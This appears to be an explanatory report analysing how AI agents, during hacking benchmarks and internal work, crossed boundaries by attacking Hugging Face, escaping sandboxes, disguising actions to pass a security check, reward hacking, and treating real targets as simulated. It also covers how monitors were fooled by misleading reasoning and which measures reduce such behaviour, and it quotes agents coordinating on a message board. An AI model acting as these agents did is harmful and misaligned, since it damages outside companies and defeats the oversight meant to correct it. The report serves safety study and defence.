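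| A habit of probing when tools fail | Boundary crossings cluster on blocked or impossible tasks | Probing was most common when tools or internet access failed | The agent with the library had a working task |
| Persistence and teamwork, applied in the wrong place | Crossings increase with larger budgets and more contact between agents | Agents with larger budgets joined the message board more often; some gave up their own chances to help | Neither trait explains why agents chose forbidden routes |

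A habit of probing is the explanation with the most direct support. OpenAI found that probing increased during training and sometimes earned reward. It saw similar behaviour in July, mostly on tasks that no model had ever solved. This explanation doesn't require the agents to have bad intentions or a general wish to cheat. It also fits the toolkit that Yudelson and Ivanov describe, because a model can use a familiar technique in a new situation without becoming worse in other ways.

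Persistence and teamwork help to explain the scale of the attack. An agent that habitually probed for weaknesses but lacked persistence would probably have tried one or two and stopped, as the models in that experiment often did. The internal research model rarely gave up. If OpenAI is right that the improvised channels grew out of the model's training in teamwork, then the model first learned an ordinary, useful skill and was later rewarded for using it in unauthorised ways.

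A broadly malicious character is the least convincing explanation. The agents' work stayed largely connected to the benchmark, and OpenAI reports that some agents found the message board and declined to join in. A general tendency to seek reward is more plausible, given the group's interest in the scorer. Measuring the internal research model's scorer gap could show whether the model had this tendency before July, but nobody has published such a measurement.

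Rewarding small cheats therefore probably made the larger violations more likely, mainly by teaching the model to look for openings in the systems around it. The evidence doesn't show how much more likely, or whether the attack would have happened without those rewards.

OpenAI's planned changes could help show which explanation is right. The company is expanding its use of scorers that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the example with eight attempts, an honest report on the hard task would then earn credit instead of losing it. This should prevent most boundary crossings if the main problem is a habit of probing when tools fail. Models that have learned a more general disposition to cheat should continue to cross boundaries on tasks that aren't broken, as the agent with the library did.

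## Did the agents know that they were crossing a boundary?

An agent that breaks into a company's systems during a test may be making an honest mistake, knowingly breaking a rule, or pursuing something unrelated to the test. These can look the same from the outside, but the reason for the break-in determines what developers can do to prevent another.

### Three explanations and their remedies

The agent may have thought that its target was simulated and that it could not hurt anybody. It may have known that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway to get a better score. Or it may have had its own goal, such as gaining access that it meant to keep after the test. How the agent would respond to a clearer warning or a repaired task depends on which explanation is correct.

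| Why the agent attacked | Would a clear statement that the target is real and off-limits stop it? | Would a solvable task stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| It thought the target was simulated | Yes | Usually, because it would have less reason to look elsewhere |
| It knew the attack was out of scope but wanted the score | Not reliably | Usually |
| It had an aim of its own | Not reliably | No |

If an agent crossed a boundary by mistake, its developer should state which systems are in scope and train it to check before acting. If it already knew the rule, those steps do little, and the developer has to stop rewarding violations, repair impossible tasks and enforce the limits from outside the agent. An agent with an aim of its own might behave well under all these measures while it waits for a better opportunity, so the developer might have to withdraw the model.

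*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a harmful act a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent. By this definition, knowingly breaking the rules for a score is misalignment even if the agent wants nothing else. The essay gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough, but a model that wanted to escape oversight would get around the filter.

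Alarming behaviour often has an innocent explanation. The essay lists ten examples, including models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems. They did this because they were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, though it looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when researchers told them that the shutdown instruction took priority. UK AISI similarly warns that a model may delete important material because of a misunderstanding or conflicting instructions.

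### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

At least some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood that their instructions did not allow it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." METR used AI tools to examine between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their own or other agents' conduct as unintended. It found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was part of the task. The sample is too small to show what share of the roughly 700 attackers knew that the attack was not allowed.

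METR concludes that the agents joined because they thought the attack might help the group cheat the scorer, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Because these agents had already spent hours in a group that was looking for ways to cheat, the figure doesn't show how an agent would respond if it found the same opportunity alone.

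Some agents also began to treat the group as an authority. One found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it could explore what they gave access to, because nobody on the board had posted a "HOLD" against using them. It did not consider whether the owner of the credentials had given permission. Another agent, deciding whether to sacrifice its own run for an experiment, wrote, "We should obey collective."

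### Refusals and reports to humans

METR describes one agent that saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. It called this malicious activity and refused to take part. A second agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, but it kept using its stolen credentials.

In another case, an agent with access to someone's email credentials considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. The first agent obeyed. The second agent objected to deceiving a person, yet it had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and been the first to extract confidential settings from the company's production machines.

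These examples show that the agents could recognise ethical limits and sometimes act on them, but METR found that such concerns rarely changed what they did. Up to a tenth of the 533 agents did not join, which is weak evidence of restraint because some may have been busy with other work or run out of budget.

No agent in METR's transcripts tried to alert a human, and a search found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to do it, and one wrote, "We can notify? No user." METR notes that they did not look for a way. A few instead raised their concerns on the message board, to the same group of agents that was causing the problem.

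A clearly marked way to contact a human might have led more agents to report the attack. When Anthropic's research model could quit without penalty, it always did so soon after losing its target. But when Anthropic reran it from a later point, where it was reasoning about whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. The July agents also had more to lose by reporting, since they were still trying to pass.

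### How three Claude models explained themselves

The Claude models had more reason to be confused, because their prompts wrongly told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. They responded in different ways when they saw evidence that this was false.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued in all four runs. Anthropic later paused one of these runs at many points and questioned the model. It said 89 percent of the time that the company was real, and 75 percent of the time that it had authorisation. When asked for probabilities, it gave on average a 47 percent chance that the organisers had arranged for a real company to take part, and a 25 percent chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

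Opus 4.7 was therefore mistaken mainly about permission. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model's behaviour hardly changed, as one would expect if it already believed the company was real. Notices that it lacked permission changed its behaviour much more. The mistake was still reckless, because an agent that sees a one-in-four chance that its target is an uninvolved company should find out before attacking.

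According to Anthropic's July account, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then wrongly decided that the internet around it was simulated. It decided this partly because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for the websites' security certificates, and partly because the date was 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model assumed that the scanners were scripted characters in the exercise.

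The research model, the newest of the three, put more effort into testing its surroundings. It used about 50,000 tokens to do so, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign that newer models might respond better, but in its later reruns the model usually carried on.

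### When a belief is convenient

A model that says its target is simulated may be honestly mistaken, or biased reasoning may have led it to a belief that let it continue. Anthropic ran several tests for this bias in its models.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the output of each action from the original run, one at a time, and judged 79 percent of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described what it saw as real after only about 1 percent of its actions. Part of this gap is reasonable because the copies had not seen the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet access.

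As the run continued, Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, which is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the run at different points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88 percent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model had seen more and more of the real internet by then, so it should have become more likely to recognize the risk.

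Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 was willing to attack because it believed the target was fake. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the target was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. If the model was willing to attack only because it thought the target was fake, it should have gone ahead much less often after seeing this evidence. Instead, it went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns with or without the evidence.

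The model abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when it was told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22 percent of reruns. Mythos 5 therefore falls between the first two explanations, because it avoided a target that was clearly real but proceeded when there was serious doubt about whether the target was real.

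In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. At those odds, an agent would hit a real target about once in every twenty attempts, on average. When Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, the model called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2 percent. When challenged this way across many conversations, the model insisted 56 percent of the time that the environment was certainly simulated, and stopped or limited its actions only 7 percent of the time.

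The research model admitted its bias more readily, but this did not always change its behaviour. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It answered no 225 times, but continued the task in 210 of those cases, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

Mythos 5 also became less likely to follow a rule the longer it worked after reading it. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped immediately in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns after reading it. A single warning at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

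Anthropic found no single cause for this bias. It may come partly from training, much of which takes place in simulated environments, where guessing that the surroundings are fake is usually correct. In one training task, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card without clear permission and reasoned that this was acceptable in a sandbox. The card was fake, but a model that learns to excuse such actions may also excuse them when it mistakes a real system for a simulation.

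### Testing newer models in a simulation

An AI auditor ran Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercise on a realistic but fake internet. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Severe harm included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system.

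In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it treated the computers as real but the people it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after describing the environment as simulated. They described it this way less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm after doing so.

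The environment was simulated, so a model that notices this and attacks a fake company has hurt nobody, and might behave well towards a real one. But a model can also mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. The simulation can't distinguish models that would make this mistake from those that wouldn't, because every time a model called its surroundings fake, it was right.

A simple formula shows how much this matters:

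harm rate = share of runs in which the model decides the target is fake × share of those runs in which it then does harm

Suppose a model decides that the target is fake in 60 percent of simulated runs and does harm in half of those, for a harm rate of 30 percent. If it would mistake a real target for a fake one 2 percent of the time, its real harm rate would be 1 percent. If it would make that mistake 50 percent of the time, the rate would be 25 percent. The simulated harm rate would be 30 percent in both cases.

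The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Some of the messages it presented as coming from humans may have read as if a language model had written them. Anthropic doesn't know how often models would meet similar conditions in ordinary use.

Replaying the original incidents avoids part of this problem because the records come from real systems. Anthropic placed newer models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time, Mythos 5.1 declined about 85 percent of the time, and Mythos 5 declined about 23 percent of the time. But Opus 5 almost never declined when it took over from the research model, which was about to attack neighbouring machines. The replays don't show what either newer model would have done from the beginning, because they covered only one turn and started partway through another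 model's work.

Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The task had no honest solution, and Anthropic told the models that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs. This is direct evidence that learning to game tests can make a model more likely to carry out such an attack, even when its instructions rule out the method. This simulation has the same weakness as the others, because the model may have known that no real company was at risk.

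### How far to trust written reasoning

Most of what is known about these agents' motives comes from the reasoning they wrote while working. Models don't always write down everything that affects their actions, and their answers to later questions can depend on the wording. Mythos 5, for instance, acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question and in 27 percent when Anthropic said that the answer was a private note.

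Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool can also produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

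Misleading reasoning can fool safeguards as well as investigators. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reviews transcripts after a run, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions. Yet the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written that it was causing harm. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but developers also need to check the actions separately.

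The July agents had less reason to make their reasoning look good, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. They wanted to disguise their actions from the scorer, but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. This makes their admissions that the attack was out of scope fairly credible. An agent also has little to gain from making up a rule and then admitting to breaking it.

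METR's summaries of that reasoning are another step removed from the agents, and METR warns that the AI analysts that wrote them may have been too charitable. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, with a harmless-sounding description, to a private Hugging Face repository. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have made the episode sound too concerning, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

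This bias makes METR's finding that agents rarely tried to mislead humans less secure, because a charitable analyst could easily overlook deception. The finding that the agents knew the attack was out of scope is stronger, because such an analyst would be more likely to leave out evidence of this than to invent it.

Changing a model's situation is a better way to test its motive than reading its reasoning. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small change to a program, but a check blocked it because of many existing errors. In 13 percent of attempts, the model went against its instructions and bypassed the check. Its reasoning suggested that it wanted to avoid the work of fixing the errors. To test this, researchers reduced the number of errors, and the model bypassed the check less often. They also let it choose how broadly its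 work would be reviewed, and did not find that it chose a narrow review more often after bypassing the check than after fixing the errors.

Anthropic could run similar tests on its own models, but METR could not run them for the July attack because it had no access to the internal research model. METR's account of what those agents knew is convincing, but its account of why they acted still depends mainly on what the agents wrote.

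### Did any agent have an aim of its own?

Neither METR nor Anthropic found good evidence that the agents had an aim unrelated to the tests. The agents' activity at Hugging Face declined partly because many of their runs had ended and partly because the attack had revealed little that would help fool the scorer. The coordinator with the large budget appeared to lose interest after other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the programs they had to attack, though its transcript ends soon afterwards. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had reason to continue.

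The closest thing the agents had to an aim besides getting a good score was helping one another. Nobody had told them to cooperate, but one agent reasoned that keeping a vulnerability it had found to itself might be unfair to others with their own tasks and deadlines. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. But the group was trying to pass the same benchmark, so helping it was still mostly a way to pursue a score.

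The evidence best fits a knowing violation by the July agents, and a mixture of mistaken belief and recklessness by the Claude models. It can't rule out a hidden aim, because a capable model could hide one by choosing actions that also have an innocent explanation. Rerunning the July agents with the same message board but only solvable tasks would help test for one. If the agents want only to pass, most should finish their work and leave Hugging Face alone.

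## Does it happen in ordinary use, and what makes it rarer?

Most AI agents do work unrelated to hacking, such as writing software or filling in spreadsheets. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked in different conditions. OpenAI had told them to attack software, had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and had given many of them tasks that no model had solved. The break-ins at Anthropic also began in hacking exercises. A sceptic can accept that these agents were chasing a score and still doubt that an agent doing someone's accounts would behave this way.

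### How rare was the combination?

OpenAI makes a version of this argument, describing the attack as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" that combined three unusual things: impossible tasks in ExploitGym, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. If any of the three had been missing, the attack might not have happened.

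The main reply is that none of the three conditions is unusual by itself. Developers want agents that can work for days, and OpenAI calls persistence crucial for complex tasks. Ordinary work often involves dead links, expired passwords and missing files, any of which can make a task impossible. Companies that run many agents have good reason to give them shared services, as OpenAI did for software packages, and agents can leave each other messages anywhere they can all write.

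The three conditions also tend to occur together. Suppose that 10 percent of runs have an impossible task, 10 percent last a very long time and 10 percent find messages from other agents. If these were independent, only 0.1 percent of runs would meet all three conditions. But an agent with an impossible task keeps working, which gives it more time to find the messages. If half the runs with impossible tasks lasted a very long time, and half of those found messages, then 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent of runs would meet all three conditions, or 25 times as many.

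OpenAI's timeline supports the reply. Agents used message boards in May and July, and by 17 June they had also begun exchanging messages on a second copy of the package service. Improvised communication was therefore a recurring problem, although only the July board led to an attack on another company's production systems.

OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. This is compatible with calling the incident an outlier, because a combination that was rare in July could become common as more people run persistent agents. Its past rarity therefore offers limited reassurance.

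### Boundary crossings in other kinds of work

Agents have crossed boundaries without being told to hack, which weakens the sceptic's argument. The first known crossings at OpenAI, in May, occurred during spreadsheet and protein-database tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. In the protein-database task, an agent used a stranger's credential, so even ordinary research had an effect outside the company. Both cases happened in training, however, where agents don't have the instructions that customers' agents receive.

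OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes cases closer to normal use. OpenAI's staff had limited access to an unreleased model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after the model behaved in ways that the company had not anticipated in its tests. The post appeared on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and does not connect these cases to the attack.

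In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a method that improved substantially on earlier results. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's rules ask participants to submit their work publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the method. Earlier models had given up on publishing when the sandbox blocked them.

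OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The model had published unreleased research, which OpenAI could not take back. It had crossed a boundary with an external effect, but this wasn't reward hacking, because the model had done the work and its result was genuine. It had two conflicting instructions and followed the one that required it to break out.

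A second case fits the definition of reward hacking better. The model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check, and openly told the user so. Copying a private solution would have let it succeed without solving the problem.

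After training the model further and adding new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. In one of the missed cases, the model found that a resource had disappeared and started connecting to other machines belonging to the same user. It also tried, without a good reason, to connect to other employees' machines, but failed. In another, it issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command never ran.

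These cases show that agents cross boundaries in internal work that doesn't involve hacking, but the rate is unknown because OpenAI did not give the total number of sessions. Some of the cases took place in evaluations, where the model had a score or record to beat.

Studies of real coding sessions give a better idea of frequency. Rogero cites an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, of conversations between programmers and coding agents. It looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the reviews of their work, and found severe cases of each in nearly 2 percent of sessions. An agent that claims to have run a test it skipped is gaming its user's approval much as it might game a scorer. But misleading a user about a program is very different from attacking another company, and the study didn't set out to measure attacks.

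Complaints that users post online can't be used to estimate a rate either, because people rarely write about a session in which nothing went wrong. The available evidence shows that test gaming and smaller boundary crossings occur in ordinary work, but not how often. The most serious known break-ins all happened during hacking tests.

### What production instructions change

After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. It compared the short, general instructions it gives its research models during evaluations with the instructions and software from Codex, its coding product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, attempts with the Codex set-up fell to less than 1 percent of the original rate.

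This is the best evidence that the July agents behaved worse than customers' agents would. The models in both set-ups were still attempting a hacking benchmark, so the difference came from the instructions and software around them, and the hacking task alone does not explain the attempts.

OpenAI reported this result as a ratio and has not published the underlying rates. If, for example, 10 percent of runs originally included an attempt, fewer than 0.1 percent would do so under the product's instructions. A developer that launched 20,000 such runs could still see up to 20 attempts. OpenAI also says only that the rate "can" fall this far, so it may not have fallen as much in every experiment. And because the company changed the instructions and the software together, it's unclear which change reduced the rate.

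The production set-up makes the agent less inclined to misbehave, since it makes fewer attempts. But the model itself is the same, so the old behaviour may return if a developer runs it with different instructions. This is a particular concern inside AI companies, where researchers often run models without the instructions that customers' agents receive.

Other agents can also weaken the effect of instructions. OpenAI describes an agent in the July attack that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Testing the production set-up with hundreds of other agents urging the model on would show whether the set-up still works under the conditions of the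 attack.

Simple requests not to cheat have worked less well. Rogero reproduces results from METR's 2025 tests, where a model reward hacked in 80 percent of its attempts at a task. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70 percent. When METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate rose to 95 percent. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Newer models can respond much better, as GPT-6 Astra did on CheatBench, but developers still have to test an instruction before relying on it.

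### Hardening the environment

A developer can also remove opportunities to cheat, whatever the agent is inclined to do. Thaman tested this with 13 models on the Reward Hacking Benchmark. The original environment followed common practice by keeping scoring scripts and related files in the same workspace as the agent's materials. Thaman then randomly varied the intermediate results, checked each step of the work, protected the scoring files and rejected malformed answers, and limited which files the agent could read.

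Together, these four changes cut the average rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 6.6) to 0.8 percent, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent. The agents completed 83.2 percent of the tasks before the changes and 82.8 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. No single change reduced exploits nearly as much as all four together. Protecting the scoring files and rejecting malformed answers, which counted as one change, reduced them by 41.5 percent on its own, and limiting file access reduced them by 36.9 percent.

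After o3 copied a file of precomputed answers in one run, Thaman removed the file from the environment, and the same model solved the task honestly. The model may have been just as inclined to cheat, but it no longer had the file to copy. Hardening can therefore produce a low cheating rate in a model that would cheat again if it found another opening.

The model in that case could solve the task honestly, but when a task is impossible, blocking one shortcut may only lead the agent to look for another. Rogero describes how, after Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain uses of GitHub, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. OpenAI had a similar experience on a larger scale. Three attempts to reach outside websites through its rebuilt package service failed on the afternoon of 6 July, but OpenAI records a successful attempt less than 36 hours later.

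Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle weaknesses, unless evaluators keep improving their environments. The 87.7 percent figure applies only to test gaming, so it can't be used to estimate how many break-ins hardening would prevent.

Preventing break-ins requires a different kind of hardening. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. It also puts two independent layers of network controls around them, so an agent that gets through one still has to get through the other. These measures limit how far an attack can spread but don't make the agent less likely to attempt one, so they are useful even if every attempt to improve its behaviour fails.

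### A way to report a broken task

OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the main causes of the July attack. An agent that believes its task is broken can keep trying, give up or cheat, and it often has no obvious way to tell anyone. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether agents would cheat less if they could report the problem.

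Gomez gave eight models from five companies nine hard programming problems with defective tests. Some of the tests rejected valid answers or contained wrong data, so a correct program could fail. The agents worked under four conditions: with no help, with a tool for reporting defects to an independent authority, with a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or writing the expected answers into the program, or with both the tool and the policy. Each model attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition.

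| What the agent had | Runs with written-in answers | Runs with edited tests | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 35 | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 12 | 23 | 9.7% |
| Both | 4 | 15 | 5.3% |

The odds of cheating were about nine times as high with neither measure as with both (95 percent confidence interval 5.0 to 16.8). Gomez separately tested a single sentence against reward hacking, which lowered the cheating rate only to 16.9 percent. The agents solved 50.6 percent of the problems with neither measure and 52.5 percent with both, according to independent checks that did not rely on the faulty tests, so they didn't cheat less simply because they gave up more often.

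Of the reports, 99.4 percent correctly identified a defect, so developers can use them to repair a task before another agent attempts it. When agents had both the tool and the policy, they never cheated in a run where they filed a report.

The two measures worked less well against the more serious form of cheating. Runs with written-in answers fell by 92 percent, but runs where the agent edited the tests fell by only 57 percent. Editing the tests is a form of tampering, which is a step closer to attacking the systems around the task. Cheating therefore became rarer, but the cases that remained were more severe on average.

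All 19 remaining cases came from two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose combined cheating rate fell from 40 to 21 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often than before when it had only the tool or only the policy, and less often when it had both. The other six models never cheated with both measures in place, but 45 attempts per model are too few to rule out occasional cheating.

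Gomez left out six models that had cheated in fewer than 8 percent of their screening runs, so the baseline rate of 23.6 percent is not typical of current models. The results also depend heavily on her choice of problems. Cheating rates on the nine ranged from 2.5 to 77.5 percent before any intervention, so a different set could have produced a larger or smaller effect.

Like the production instructions, a reporting channel changes what the agent is inclined to do without retraining it. The experiment covered small programming tasks, but two other results suggest that a reporting channel or the option to quit can also help when the stakes are higher. In Gomez's earlier study of ten models in a simulated blackmail scenario, a reporting channel reduced harmful actions from 38.7 to 1.2 percent. Anthropic's research model quickly abandoned its broken exercise in reruns where it could quit without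 penalty.

The exit has to work, though. The command that should have let the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 quit its exercise did not work. An agent may also not use a working exit. Gomez cites a study of 13 models on tasks they could not complete, in which most models stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have. OpenAI plans to reward agents in training for stopping safely, which could make them more likely to use an exit.

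### Clear limits and solvable tasks

The written policy in Gomez's experiment reduced this behavior more than the reporting tool did, probably because it listed exactly which shortcuts were forbidden. Agents don't always know which ones are. OpenAI points out that developers often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training. A clear statement of scope would have helped the agent that copied a hidden software library, which asked itself whether this was allowed, then decided, "We just need solve. Fine."

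A good scope statement specifies which systems the agent may touch and who can permit it to go further. The agent that accepted "GO" from another agent needed both. Evidence from more serious simulations is encouraging. Clearer instructions from AISI nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets, and a direct prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from interacting with the real company in Anthropic's reruns.

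A scope statement changes what an agent is inclined to do only if the agent remembers and accepts it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained specifically to remember them stayed within them for longer. Without such training, developers may need to repeat the limits during a run. The effect of reminders on Claude Mythos 5 faded, which also suggests this. A scope statement can't contain an agent that ignores it, so it can't replace a secure sandbox.

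Giving agents solvable tasks removes the pressure that leads many of them to cheat. When Gomez ran the same models on nine problems with sound tests, cheating fell almost to zero. But solvable tasks don't make an agent more honest, and the same agent may cheat on the next broken task it receives. Agents also cheat on tasks that are possible but very hard, as they did in the experiment by Desai and colleagues.

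Test designers can find many broken tasks by requiring a working solution to each task before using it. This is harder for hacking benchmarks because, METR notes, it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw in a program can be exploited. In ordinary use, nobody can check every task in advance. A user who asks an agent to update a report may not know that a file has been deleted or that a password has expired. It is more practical to give that user's agent a reliable way to stop and ask than to guarantee that every task can be done.
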